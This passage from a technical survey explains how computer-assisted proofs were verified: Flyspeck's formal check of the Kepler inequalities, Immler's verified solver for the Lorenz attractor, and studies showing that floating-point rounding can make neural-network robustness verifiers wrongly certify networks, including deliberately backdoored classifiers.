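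- g″(x) = 2x/(1 + x²)², which falls from 0.5 at x = 1 to 0.16 at x = 2, so M = 0.5.

Then e = 0.693 · 0.5 + ½ · 0.5 · 0.25 = 0.409, and the range lies in

[0.517 − 0.409, 0.518 + 0.409] = [0.108, 0.927].

This proves that g is positive on [1, 2], with a single evaluation of the arctangent. The true range is about [0.215, 0.893].

Hales and colleagues print g″ with the wrong sign, which makes no difference because only its absolute value enters e. They also use its exact range, whereas the natural extension of the formula gives [0.08, 1]. With M = 1, the final interval widens to about [0.045, 0.990], which still proves that g is positive.

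The advantage over plain intervals grows as the boxes shrink. At one end of the interval, the linear term raises g by |g′(y)|·w. The quadratic term can lower the true value there by at most ½M·w², but the upper bound adds ½M·w², so in exact arithmetic it exceeds the maximum by at most M·w². Halving a box's width cuts this limit to a quarter, whereas the overshoot of the natural extension typically only halves. In six variables, halving the margin in the inequality therefore multiplies the number of equal boxes needed by up to 8, compared with 64 for the natural extension.

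With several variables, the formula for e adds up |∂f/∂xᵢ|·wᵢ over all variables and half of |∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ|·wᵢwⱼ over all pairs. A function of six variables has 21 different second derivatives to bound, so each box takes a lot of computation.

The same data can show that a function is monotone. In the example, g′ stays within M·w = 0.25 of its value at the midpoint, so it lies between 0.442 and 0.943. Since g′ is positive, g increases throughout [1, 2] and is largest at 2.

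### The solution certificate

The OCaml version of the search program originally returned only whether the inequality was true, or that the search had failed. Alexey Solovyev changed it to return what Solovyev and Hales call a solution certificate. This is a tree with four main kinds of node:

- **Pass.** The computed bound is negative on this box.
- **Glue.** The box splits in half along a given variable, and each half has its own certificate. If the function is convex in that variable, the two certificates need to cover only two opposite faces, since the maximum must lie on one of them.
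- **Monotone.** Certain partial derivatives have constant sign, so the proof continues on a face of the box.
- **Reference.** An earlier theorem already covers this box.

The certificate stores no coordinates for the smaller boxes. The checker computes them from the original box and the cuts, as with the hyperbolic-manifold tree.

Solovyev and Hales show how references work by proving x − 2 < 0 on [−1, 1]. The search cuts the interval at 0, and the function is increasing on both halves, so only the right endpoint of each half needs checking. For the right half this is x = 1, where the value is −1. For the left half it is x = 0, which the search leaves to the right half. The resulting certificate is not ready for formal checking, because it doesn't show where the proof for x = 0 comes from.

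Another program therefore turns it into an ordered list. The first entry proves the inequality on [0, 1]. The second proves it on [−1, 0], using monotonicity and a reference to the first theorem, which covers the point 0. The third combines the two results. Each entry may refer only to earlier ones, so two neighbouring boxes can never rely on each other for the same missing point, which was the danger in the earlier example of −x² − 1.

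The search also records hints that save time, such as whether plain interval arithmetic is enough for a box, how many digits of precision the calculation needs and, for an inequality with alternatives, which function to use. The tool that Solovyev and Hales described in 2013 could not handle such inequalities, but the final version could.

If a box doesn't satisfy the inequality or the suggested precision is too low, HOL Light fails to derive the theorem for that box and the proof stops.

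### Replaying a certificate in HOL Light

For each leaf that needs a Taylor bound, HOL Light derives theorems that bound the function and its first derivatives at the midpoint, and its second derivatives on the whole box. It then applies a formal multivariate Taylor theorem, which Solovyev and Hales had to add because the standard library covered only one variable. At the other nodes, HOL Light combines these results until it has a theorem about the original box.

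All of this uses the slow software arithmetic described earlier, and Solovyev put much effort into speeding it up. HOL Light normally writes whole numbers in base 2, but the 2013 tests used base 200. According to Solovyev and Hales's formulas, this makes addition about 8 times faster and multiplication about 58 times faster. Solovyev also stored large addition and multiplication tables as theorems, so HOL Light could look up results instead of deriving them, and he saved intermediate results for reuse.

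### Inequalities that allow equality

A few of the Kepler inequalities have the form f ≤ 0, with f equal to zero at some point of the box. As explained earlier, subdivision alone can run forever near such a point. In every case that arises in Flyspeck, the point x₀ is a corner of the box, and Hales and colleagues use a proof in three steps:

1. Exact arithmetic shows that f(x₀) = 0.
2. The usual method shows that f < 0 outside a small neighbourhood of x₀.
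3. Inside the neighbourhood, interval bounds show that every partial derivative has the sign that puts the maximum of f at x₀.

The inequality x² − x ≤ 0 on [0, 1/2] is a small example, with equality at 0. On [0, b], the natural extension gives the upper bound b², which is positive however small b is. But the derivative 2x − 1 lies between −1 and −1/2 on [0, 1/4], so the function decreases there and its maximum is 0, at x = 0. The natural extension gives upper bounds of −7/64 on [1/4, 3/8] and −1/8 on [3/8, 1/2], which completes the proof.

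The third step relies on x₀ being a corner. At a maximum in the interior of the box, all the partial derivatives are zero, so this step could not show that they have the required signs.

### What the formal check cost

In 2013 the project had 985 inequalities, which the C++ program could check in about 10 hours. Of these, 683 took less than 10 seconds each. Solovyev and Hales estimated the slowdown in HOL Light from tests on easy inequalities, which took 2,000 to 4,000 times as long as in C++. One inequality about the angle between two faces of a tetrahedron took 8 seconds in C++ and more than four hours in HOL Light.

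The full computation ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud in July and August 2014. The team divided the boxes in advance to create more than 23,000 smaller inequalities, so that many processor cores could work at once. The computation took about 5,000 processor hours, or less than a week on 32 cores. That is roughly 500 times the C++ figure, though the ratio is only approximate because the machines were different. The slowdown was much smaller than the tests had suggested, and Hales credits Solovyev's optimisations with making the computation feasible.

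Radboud University repeated the verification in October 2014 and got identical results, using about 9,370 processor hours over six days. According to Hales, at least three groups have checked every part of the formal proof: the Flyspeck team, Josef Urban, and an anonymous referee. This time a referee could rerun the whole verification without having to judge whether the interval code was correct.

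Hales thinks the entire proof could eventually run on one laptop. The program spends most of its time on "hot spots", small boxes where the functions are close to zero. It centres its Taylor approximation on the middle of each box, but Hales suggests centring it on the point where the function is largest. The program also recomputes the bounds on second derivatives each time it cuts a box, even though the bounds from the larger box remain valid. The 1998 programs avoided some of this work by computing such bounds in advance, a technique that Hales says the project dropped "for no good reason".

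### What the formal proof relies on

The most important trusted program is HOL Light's kernel, which has ten rules of inference, three axioms and a few hundred lines of code. The type system of OCaml, the language HOL Light is written in, prevents other code from creating a theorem except through the kernel. A mistake in the code for Taylor bounds can therefore make a proof fail, but it can't produce a false theorem as long as the kernel, OCaml and the hardware work correctly.

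Splitting the work over many sessions adds another trusted component. HOL Light normally cannot pass a theorem from one session to another, so a new session has to repeat the proof. To avoid repeating 5,000 hours of work, the team wrote a modified version that accepts theorems from other sessions. When a session proves a theorem, this version writes out the theorem with the full history of its constants, types and axioms, because the same formula would mean something different if one of its constants were defined differently. It then saves an MD5 hash of this text, a short fingerprint. Another session may import the theorem if it produces the same fingerprint.

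The team used this version only to assemble the pieces into one theorem containing all the nonlinear inequalities. According to Flyspeck's completion announcement (2014), this step was meant to ensure that no piece had been lost among the processors.

A fingerprint is weaker evidence than a certificate because it records only that some session reported a proof. A user has to trust that session and the stored files. An accidental match between two different theorems is extremely unlikely, but cryptographers have been able to construct different texts with the same MD5 hash since 2004. Hales and colleagues advise auditors to inspect the modified program, and quote Mark Adams's advice to assume malicious intent.

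The formal proof has a further gap because it uses two proof assistants. The team proved in Isabelle that its list of possible counterexample graphs is complete, and translated that statement by hand into HOL Light, where it is an unproved assumption. Hales calls this step "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project". The Isabelle proof also runs generated program code instead of deriving every step in Isabelle's kernel, so it relies on a larger trusted code base.

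The main HOL Light theorem states that the Kepler conjecture follows if the nonlinear inequalities and the graph classification hold. Adams exported a version of this proof and replayed it in HOL Zero, a related proof assistant designed to be especially trustworthy. The replay is good evidence against an error in HOL Light's handling of the main argument, but it does not recheck the inequalities, because the exported version assumes the results of all the large computations.

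Someone also has to confirm that the final theorem means what it should. The team kept it simple by avoiding any mention of volume or limits. For every packing by balls of radius 1, there is a constant c such that a spherical container of radius r ≥ 1 holds at most

πr³/√18 + cr²

ball centres. Since a container of radius r has r³ times the volume of one ball, dividing by r³ gives the density π/√18 plus an error of c/r, which disappears as the container grows.

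### The status of the 1998 proof

Formalisation led to hundreds of small corrections, and Hales and colleagues consider the flaw in the main estimate the most significant error found. The work also exposed a bug in the original Java program for listing graphs. The 1998 computation never triggered the bug, but it left two graphs out of an early draft of the new proof.

The errors these papers describe in detail were gaps in arguments, wrong constants, missing definitions and a programming mistake, and none came from rounding.

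Flyspeck does not certify the original programs. It proved the Kepler conjecture with a revised argument, different inequalities and new code, so the result no longer depends on the 1998 proof or its code. For the same reason, Hales and colleagues say they cannot assert that the 1998 proof is free of errors or its code free of bugs.

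## Repeating the Lorenz computation: a second implementation and a verified solver

Flyspeck replaced the original Kepler computation with new inequalities and new code. For the Lorenz proof, two later researchers instead kept Tucker's argument and checked its numbers. Tommy Ekola recomputed them with a different numerical method. Fabian Immler proved a differential equation solver correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and ran it on Tucker's output.

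### Ekola's recomputation

*A Numerical Study of the Lorenz and Lorenz-Stenflo Systems* is Ekola's 2005 doctoral thesis at KTH in Stockholm. It computes the same kind of data about the return map as Tucker's program, but does not enclose solutions in rectangles. Ekola integrated the equations numerically, solved optimisation problems, and changed to normal-form coordinates near the origin.

An optimiser estimates the range of a function by searching for the points where the function is largest and smallest, so it reports a range that is too narrow if it misses either one. An interval program reports a range that is too wide. If the two results are close together, the true range probably lies between them. This is only evidence, because ordinary numerical integration has errors of unknown size and nothing guarantees that the optimiser found the largest and smallest values.

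Ekola stored the data in a graph and reduced proving that a strange attractor exists to a few graph problems. One natural way to do this is to make each small piece of the plane a vertex and draw an arrow from it to every piece that its points can reach. A trapping region is then a set of vertices that no arrow leaves, and a lower bound on stretching is a lower bound on the product of the stretching factors along a path.

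Ekola concludes that the computations support the existence of a strange attractor in the Lorenz system and in a higher-dimensional system that the physicist Lennart Stenflo introduced. The computations do not prove it, because they have no error bounds. Their agreement with Tucker's results makes a large programming error in either computation unlikely, since two people rarely make the same mistake independently. However, the comparison would not reveal an enclosure in Tucker's program that is too narrow by less than Ekola's numerical error.

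A second implementation also cannot expose a mistake in something both calculations assume. Both rely on Tucker's reduction to a return map and use a normal form near the origin. Shared mistakes are a realistic concern even for software that claims to be rigorous. *A Verified ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem* (Immler, 2018), a doctoral thesis that Tucker helped examine, cites two examples. Mahboubi and colleagues found bugs in the code of supposedly rigorous solvers, and Bünger found a flaw in the mathematics behind an optimisation that one such solver uses. A second implementation of that optimisation would produce the same wrong answers.

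### Checking a region that someone else found

Immler proved the mathematics and the algorithm together, then used the resulting program to check Tucker's numbers. Tucker's program had to grow a trapping region, recomputing repeatedly as cones widened. Immler's program started with the finished list of pieces, so it only had to follow each piece around one loop and confirm that it returned to the list as claimed. The pieces can be checked independently, in any order and on many processors.

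Tucker's published result file has 7,258 lines. Immler merged some of them and slightly loosened some of the bounds, which left 400 entries. The loosening was necessary because the new solver's approximations differ a little from Tucker's, so a bound that one program just meets might fail in the other. The region doesn't have to match Tucker's exactly, because any trapping region with suitable cones and expansion would work for the proof.

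Loosening the data is not automatically safe, however. A wider cone is easier for arriving vectors to land in, but it also contains more starting directions, and these might return outside their target cones. The check therefore has to use the loosened values at both the start and the end of the loop.

Each entry contains:

- whole numbers that place a rectangle on the plane x₃ = 27, in units of 1/256;
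- the two angles that bound its cone;
- two lower bounds on stretching, one for vectors that start in the rectangle and one for vectors that arrive there;
- whole numbers that indicate which entries the solutions should return to;
- a flag for rectangles whose solutions pass through the small cube around the origin.

A cone contains arbitrarily long vectors, but the solver works with bounded sets. Immler therefore follows only the line segment between the tips of two vectors of length 1, one along each edge of the cone. Every other vector in the cone is a multiple of one on this segment, and because the derivative is linear, its image is the same multiple of that vector's image. The vectors on the segment have length at most 1, so if all their images have length at least E, the map stretches every vector in the cone by at least a factor of E.

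For each entry, the program then does the following:

1. It encloses all the points where solutions from the rectangle return to the plane, together with the images of the segment.
2. It cuts this enclosure along the edges of the rectangles in the list, so that each piece lies in a single rectangle.
3. For each piece, it checks that one of the indicated entries contains the points, that the directions lie in that entry's cone, and that the vectors have stretched enough to meet both bounds.

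Immler proved in Isabelle that if all 400 entries pass, the trapping region, the invariant cones and the stated stretching factors are correct at every point outside the curve Γ. This result also relies on an assumption about the cube around the origin, discussed below, but not on Tucker's C++ code. If RODES had lost a rectangle and closed its list too early, the new check should have failed when some solutions returned outside the region.

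### Why zonotopes replaced boxes

Tucker controlled the wrapping effect by cutting rectangles into smaller ones. Immler's solver also splits large sets, but it reduces the wrapping effect with affine arithmetic. Affine arithmetic represents each quantity as a centre plus multiples of symbols that range over [−1, 1], so x in [0, 2] becomes 1 + ε₁. Subtracting x from itself then gives exactly 0, whereas interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2]. Gabai and colleagues used a similar representation for hyperbolic manifolds.

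Several coordinates that share symbols describe a zonotope, a convex shape with flat sides that is symmetric about its centre. A tilted square is a zonotope, so turning a square doesn't require a larger box around it. If the original square is (ε₁, ε₂), a turn of 45° gives

((ε₁ − ε₂)/√2, (ε₁ + ε₂)/√2).

In exact arithmetic, eight such turns lead back to (ε₁, ε₂), but with upright boxes they made the sides 16 times as long.

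Nonlinear operations still lose information. The product of 1 + ε₁ with itself is 1 + 2ε₁ + ε₁², and the last term doesn't fit the format. The program replaces it with a new symbol ε₂, which gives 1 + 2ε₁ + ε₂ and the range [−2, 4], although the true range is [0, 4]. Rounding errors also become new symbols. As the symbols accumulate, the program slows down, so it occasionally merges the small ones and loses the information about how they were related.

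Zonotopes also make it harder to find where solutions cross a plane. Tucker's rectangles moved from one plane to the next, so the crossing was part of each step. Computing the exact intersection of a zonotope and a plane can take time exponential in the number of symbols. Immler uses an approximate method by Girard and Le Guernic, which projects the zonotope onto two dimensions and intersects the resulting polygon with a line. Repeating this for several directions gives bounds that enclose the true intersection. The formal proof of this part alone is about 5,000 lines long.

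The solver also replaces Euler's method with a two-stage Runge–Kutta method, whose error in one step shrinks with the cube of the step size. Unlike the Runge–Kutta method in Tucker's sanity check, Immler's version has a proved enclosure of the error. To compute it, the program first encloses the motion during the whole step by guessing an enclosure and confirming it, as in the earlier example of x′ = −x.

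### What the correctness proof covers

The main theorem about the solver states that any result the program returns contains the return point and the derivative for every starting point and direction supplied. The theorem does not guarantee that the program returns a result.

The proof covers the bookkeeping as well as the arithmetic. When the program splits a set, the specification requires the two parts to cover the original. The proof also shows that, throughout the main loop, every starting point flows either into a set still waiting to be processed or into one that has stopped just before a plane. Code that dropped half of a set would violate this condition, so the proof addresses a danger that Tucker's sampling test covered only partly.

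The program can use any step size and split a set at any point without proving that the choice is a good one, because a poor choice only widens the result or wastes time. Immler also placed some intermediate planes by hand, and the final theorem doesn't depend on where they are. However, the solver must ensure that solutions don't cross a later plane too early, because otherwise it might treat a second crossing as the first.

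The solver uses software floating-point arithmetic, so its results don't depend on the processor's rounding mode.

All this took more than 43,000 lines of Isabelle. About 3,000 of them concern the Lorenz attractor, and the rest also apply to other differential equations.

### The cost of the verified computation

Immler's first attempt was much slower and proved less. *A Verified Enclosure for the Lorenz Attractor* (Immler, 2015) checked a trapping region of 14,816 squares on 1,024 supercomputer cores. It left out the derivatives because Isabelle had no proof yet that the flow was differentiable, and it stopped following solutions that came close to the origin.

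| Computation | CPU time |
|---|---|
| Immler's 2015 version, without derivatives | about 7,000 hours |
| Immler's 2018 version, without derivatives | about 3 hours |
| Immler's 2018 version, with derivatives | 131 hours 52 minutes |
| Tucker's C++ program, rerun by Immler | 30 hours 24 minutes |

Immler attributes most of the improvement between the two verified versions to splitting sets less often and using fewer intermediate planes. The full check took about six and a half hours on a machine with 22 cores. It used 4.3 times as much CPU time as Tucker's program, but this ratio is only a rough guide to how much CPU time verification adds, because Immler ran Tucker's C++ program in a virtual machine on different hardware. The two programs also use different algorithms, and Tucker's had to find the region that Immler's was given.

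### Compiled code or kernel steps

The verified solver is fast because it runs as machine code, so Isabelle doesn't have to derive each arithmetic step by logical rules. Isabelle translates the solver's definition into Standard ML, which the Poly/ML compiler turns into machine code. If the solver returns "true", Isabelle accepts the corresponding statement as a theorem. A component that supplies theorems without deriving them in the kernel is called an oracle.

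A user therefore has to trust the compiler, the library for large integers, and the translation into Standard ML, which nobody had proved correct for this setup. Isabelle itself runs on Poly/ML, so its users already had to trust that compiler. When Immler published the solver, other researchers were working on verified translation to CakeML, a version of ML with a verified implementation, which would reduce the amount of code users have to trust.

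Solovyev's tool for the Kepler inequalities needed no oracle, because HOL Light's kernel derived every step, but it took roughly 500 times as long as the C++ version. At the same ratio, Tucker's 30-hour computation would take about 15,000 hours, or nearly a month on 22 cores. This is only an illustration, since the two problems involve different calculations.

Lean's kernel likewise runs the verified checker for the newer Noperthedron proof. This approach works as long as the computation is small enough for the kernel to finish.

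For the 2015 Lorenz computation, Immler compiled the solver outside Isabelle and ran it as an ordinary program, so the full result did not become an Isabelle theorem. Only a test on 33 of the 14,816 squares ran inside Isabelle and produced a theorem, again through the oracle.

In the public archive of Isabelle proofs, the 2018 version does not run the full check. *Theory Lorenz_C0* runs the check without derivatives as part of a proof, but *Theory Lorenz_C1* only assumes that the full check succeeds. The command that would run the full check is commented out, with the remark "very very slow: about 50 CPU hours", and the surrounding proof ends in "oops", Isabelle's keyword for abandoning a proof. Anyone who processes the archive as it stands therefore gets a theorem about what follows if the full check succeeds. To confirm that it succeeds, they have to restore the command and run it, or rely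 on the run that Immler reported.

### The parts that remain on paper

The verified computation cannot follow solutions through the cube around the origin, for the same reason that Tucker's could not. It confirms that solutions enter through a thin strip on the top face, where x₂ is within 0.00015 of zero, and that the vectors it tracks are almost parallel to the x₁-axis. It then resumes from the assumption that solutions leave through one of two small regions, with x₁ between 0.088 and 0.12 or between −0.12 and −0.088, and directions in a stated range.

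Immler derived these exit regions from Tucker's normal form analysis, but did not verify the analysis or the derivation. The archived theorem includes the assumption under the name NF. Proving it would require formalising more than 24 pages of Tucker's paper, including the theory of power series in several variables and the convergence estimates. The two programs that support those pages should be easier to verify, because they mostly evaluate a long list of fixed arithmetic expressions.

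To be correct, such an assumption must exclude every solution that converges to the origin. For example, the solution that starts at (0, 0, 0.1) moves straight down the vertical axis towards the origin and never leaves the cube. The formula printed in Immler's article has no such exception and is false if read literally. A false assumption would make the theorem worthless, so an auditor should check that the definition of NF in the archive includes the exception.

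The second gap is the step from the numerical facts to a chaotic attractor. For the 400 loosened entries, Immler used an unverified program to repeat Tucker's check that segments stretch enough between cuts. Isabelle also has no proof that the stable leaves exist, or that collapsing them reduces the return map to a function of one variable. Those proofs require a theory of differentiable manifolds and a theorem about structures that a map leaves unchanged.

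So Isabelle certifies much of what Tucker's main program computed, given the assumption about the cube. It does not certify the theorem that the Lorenz attractor exists, because that theorem still depends on Tucker's written analysis.

### Work since 2018

No published work appears to have closed either gap. Roberts, Lewis and Immler (2019) discussed a possible Lean version of the proof in *Stretch goal*, where Immler wrote that verifying the analytical part "would be completely novel". The solver's archive entry, *Ordinary Differential Equations*, lists its last change in September 2017, and the main theorem still assumed NF in November 2026.

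Formalisation of related mathematics has progressed. *What is the point of computers?* (2021) lists a formal proof by Immler and Tan of the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, which describes the long-term behaviour of flows in the plane. That theorem doesn't help with the Lorenz equations, whose chaotic motion needs three dimensions. *Integral Curves and Flows on Banach Manifolds in Lean* (2026) formalises flows on manifolds, which is closer to what the final step requires, but formalising the theorem that produces the stable leaves is a separate task. *Formal verification of tilt estimation using the Rocq prover* (2026) adds a theory of differential equations to the Rocq proof assistant, but notes that Isabelle already had the fundamental results.

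Formalising the remaining pages would take a lot of work, but people no longer have to write every line of such a proof. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) points out that nobody has to trust an agent that writes a Lean proof, because Lean's kernel checks every step. People would still have to check that the definitions and the final statement match Tucker's theorem.

They would also have to check both the axioms and the theorem's hypotheses for assumptions. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, and *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (2026), which also concerns differential equations, reports such lists for 483 formal statements, each of which depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. But these lists don't include a theorem's hypotheses. If someone translated Immler's result into Lean and kept NF as a hypothesis,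 the list could still contain only the standard axioms, and only a person reading the theorem statement would notice that part of the proof was missing.

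## How network verifiers have given wrong answers

Most verifiers give no evidence for the answer "verified", so the main way to show that answer is wrong is to find an input in the region that breaks the property. Researchers have found such inputs by running experiments that targeted rounding and by running many verifiers on the same problems.

Rounding can make a verifier's answer wrong in two ways. The verifier's own rounding errors may make its bound slightly too optimistic. Or the bound may be correct for the network in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors in the running network may lead to a different label.

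### Inputs at the edge of a robustness claim

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested the complete verifier MIPVerify. It turns the robustness question into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear inequalities in which some variables, here those recording the phases of the ReLUs, must be whole numbers. A commercial solver, Gurobi, then searches the region for the correct label's smallest lead over the other labels. If that lead is positive, MIPVerify reports that the network is robust. Gurobi works in double precision and does not guarantee that its result accounts for rounding.

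Jia and Rinard trained one small network on the handwritten digits of MNIST and another on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. From each dataset they took 32 images on which MIPVerify had verified the network. They changed the brightness of each image until MIPVerify only just reported robustness, then searched the permitted region for an input that the running network misclassified. Software can compute a convolutional layer in several ways that round differently, so they repeated the search for five implementations available in PyTorch.

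They found a counterexample in 82 of the 320 cases, 66 on CIFAR-10 and 16 on MNIST. All five implementations failed at least once on each dataset. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82, the most of any implementation. Some of the other 238 searches failed because MIPVerify ran out of time, so those 238 cases are not evidence that its answers were right.

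CROWN, an incomplete verifier, did not wrongly verify any of the same borderline images, because its bounds overshoot by enough to leave room for rounding error. It verified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the borderline versions. However, when Jia and Rinard chose the network as well as the input, they built a network that CROWN reported as robust and that failed under all five implementations.

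### The network on paper and the network that runs

In 2021 Zombori and colleagues built a network with a backdoor, a hidden part that changes the output when the input contains a certain trigger. A complete verifier reported the network as robust because of numerical errors in its solver. A solver that accounted for these errors would not have this weakness.

Szász and colleagues studied a problem that remains even if the verifier makes no errors. They distinguish the theoretical network, which is the function over the real numbers that the weights define, from the deployed network, which is the program that runs. The program's output depends on the number format, the order of additions, the libraries and the hardware, and may differ between two runs on the same input. A verifier is theoretically sound if its answers are true of the function. To be practically sound, it must cover every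 output the program could produce.

The image classifiers described earlier, whose labels change with the order of additions, come from this work. Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers on the first 100 MNIST test images, using Zombori's network, one network with a backdoor that reacts to the number format, and three with backdoors that react to the order of additions. In the table, "caught" means that the verifier certified none of the images.

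| Verifier | Number format | Order, easy | Order, harder | Order, hardest | Zombori's network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB | missed | caught | missed | missed | missed |
| β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | missed | caught | missed | missed | caught |
| DeepPoly, DeepZ | missed | caught | caught | missed | caught |
| RefinePoly | missed | caught | caught | missed | missed |
| RefineZono | missed | caught | caught | missed | solver error |

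(The β-CROWN entry for Zombori's network is for double precision, since there was no single-precision version to test.)

All eight verifiers missed the backdoor that depends on the number format, because each analysed the network in one format and a different format triggered the backdoor. The successes in the "harder" column were partly luck. Some verifiers compute wider intervals than necessary, or may happen to add in a different order, and so cover the bad output without being guaranteed to.

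The backdoor in the "hardest" column never switched on in the eight computing environments that Szász and colleagues tried. The verifiers had failed to exclude a behaviour that the program could in principle show, but nobody observed it. The other backdoors did switch on in at least one environment.

If the deployed program always adds numbers in one known order and format, interval bounds computed in that order and format contain its output. Otherwise, the verifier needs to find an order that produces the most extreme result. Sorting the numbers by size doesn't always give that order, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the general problem is NP-hard.

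### Are rounding errors too small to matter?

One could object that rounding errors are tiny, so they can change a label only when two scores are almost equal. Jia and Rinard had to search for such inputs, and Szász and colleagues had to build unusual networks.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) offers the best test of this reply, because the certifier it examines makes no rounding errors of its own. Tobler and colleagues wrote the certifier to compute in exact fractions and formally proved it correct for networks over the real numbers. The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant L, a number such that moving the input by a distance d changes the winning label's lead over a rival by at most L·d. For example, if the lead is 2 and L is 5, moving the input by up to 0.3 can reduce the lead by at most 1.5, so the label cannot change and the certifier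 accepts.

Like CROWN, this method leaves slack, since L is usually larger than necessary. Murray showed that the slack does not always absorb the rounding in the running network, collecting 30 false certificates on each of three image networks in float32, the 32-bit format, before stopping the search. The distances involved were between about 4·10⁻⁸ and 2·10⁻⁶, whereas people normally certify these networks at distances between 0.141 and 0.3.

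Murray then searched at those normal distances, using ordinary test images and allowing only pixel values that an 8-bit image file can store. The search found no false certificates on the three trained networks. The search was not exhaustive, but its result is good evidence for the reply for ordinary float32 networks.

The result changes if someone else controls the weights. Murray altered the MNIST network by adding large constants that a later layer cancels. In real arithmetic the change makes almost no difference. In float32, numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so rounding removes the finer digits of the signal before the constants cancel. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images at the normal distance. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within that distance that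 the running network labelled differently. Murray also found such counterexamples for 204 certified images (2.5%) from Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing images, and 370 (7.9%) from CIFAR-10. The search could miss counterexamples, so the true numbers may be higher.

The certifier cannot distinguish the altered network from the original, because the Lipschitz constants are the same and the leads are nearly the same. So the reply, though true of many networks, relies on a property that the verifier never checks. A company that trains its own network and runs it in float32 may reasonably assume that the property holds. That is a poor assumption for someone using verification to decide whether to accept a stranger's network, the situation Jia and Rinard had in mind.

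A safety margin doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. One could verify a network for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel and claim robustness only up to 0.09999. Jia and Rinard object that nobody has proved such a margin large enough, and that a network can amplify rounding errors by any amount. Rounding errors are also larger at lower precision. In the 16-bit format float16, Murray found false certificates at distances of up to about 0.009.

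### Which verifiers bound rounding, and what it costs

According to Murray, most of the well-known verifiers assume real arithmetic both for the network and for their own calculations. The list includes α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV. The exceptions protect against different things:

- **PyRAT** uses rounded interval arithmetic, which deals with the rounding in its own bounds. Its developers claim floating-point soundness only when it runs on a CPU.
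- **DeepZ and DeepPoly** add allowances for rounding in the network. Murray counts them as sound for floating-point execution, but both missed two of the backdoors in the table above. The guarantee therefore depends on the program using the format and order of additions that the analysis assumes.
- **FMIPVerify** combines mixed-integer linear programming with intervals. Its published tests used images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels and networks about a tenth the size of Murray's.
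- **QNNVerifier**, and a separate project by Manino and colleagues, translate the network into C and pass it to a general program verifier that models floating-point arithmetic. The benchmark from Manino's group goes up to 170,000 parameters, and the program verifiers solve few of its problems.

Murray's own method keeps the Lipschitz check but requires a larger lead. The lead must exceed L times the distance plus a bound on the rounding error in the lead, both at the image and at every other input within that distance. No Lipschitz constant can account for rounding, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The method must also rule out overflow, where a number becomes too large for the format.

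The penalty depends heavily on the task. The next table gives the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and the tool certifies. GPUPoly is a version of DeepPoly that runs on graphics processors.

| Data set | Murray, real arithmetic | Murray, float32 | GPUPoly, real arithmetic | GPUPoly, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 97.09 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 49.43 | 0.02 |
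| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 41.26 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 74.46 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST, balanced | 71.25 | 68.33 | 54.54 | 0.00 |

The comparison favours GPUPoly in one respect, since it had to certify a smaller region around each image. Murray also tried a modified GPUPoly that deliberately undercounts the float32 rounding, which did better but still reached only 3% on CIFAR-10 and 17.49% on Fashion MNIST. GPUPoly attaches an allowance to every product in its analysis, and these allowances multiply through the layers. Murray's method adds a single allowance to the final lead.

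On CIFAR-10, Murray's method loses more than half of its certificates. Measuring the network in higher precision before deployment tightens the bound and brings the figure back to 27.52%. Both tools keep all their certificates in double precision, but neither certifies anything useful in float16.

Worst-case bounds on rounding error are large partly because they cover combinations of errors that hardly ever occur. In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) measured rounding differences on four types of GPU while designing a way to check that a cloud provider has run the promised network. For transformer networks, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the worst-case bounds. Limits set from such measurements are much tighter, but they describe what usually happens, so cannot replace the bounds in a proof.

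Even Murray's guarantee covers only networks that follow standard floating-point rules, so it doesn't apply to hardware that fuses operations or uses special low-precision arithmetic. Murray proved the theory in the Rocq proof assistant, but the certifier that produced these figures is a separate Python program that nobody has formally verified.

Another solution is to change the network. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps, large enough that every implementation can round to the same value. The verifier and the deployed program would then compute exactly the same results. But Jia and Rinard note that researchers know much less about training and verifying such networks.

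### Wrong results in the verifier competition

The experiments described so far were designed to make verifiers fail. Results from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, give some idea of how often verifiers fail on ordinary benchmarks.

In 2025 and 2026, a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, while "unknown" and timeouts scored zero. One mistake cancels fifteen correct answers, so a tool still gains points overall if fewer than one in sixteen of its answers are wrong.

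The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, explain that when tools disagree, a tool that answers "violated" has to prove it by supplying an input. The organisers run that input through a standard program called ONNX Runtime and ignore any output values the tool supplies. A tool that answers "verified" doesn't have to supply any proof, and its answer stands unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

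Rounding complicates even this simple test. Earlier competitions allowed a counterexample to miss the stated conditions by a small tolerance. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, point out that one tool could then correctly prove the original property while another found a counterexample to the relaxed one. Since 2026 the input must satisfy its conditions exactly. If the output misses its conditions by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample doesn't count against tools that answered "verified".

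The new rule makes the judgement repeatable because everyone uses the same version of ONNX Runtime. It also means the organisers judge a claim about real numbers by running one particular floating-point program. Ladner and colleagues accept that very close cases could still give different results on another system.

Thirteen tools took part in 2026. On the 24 benchmarks of the main track, eight of them gave wrong results.

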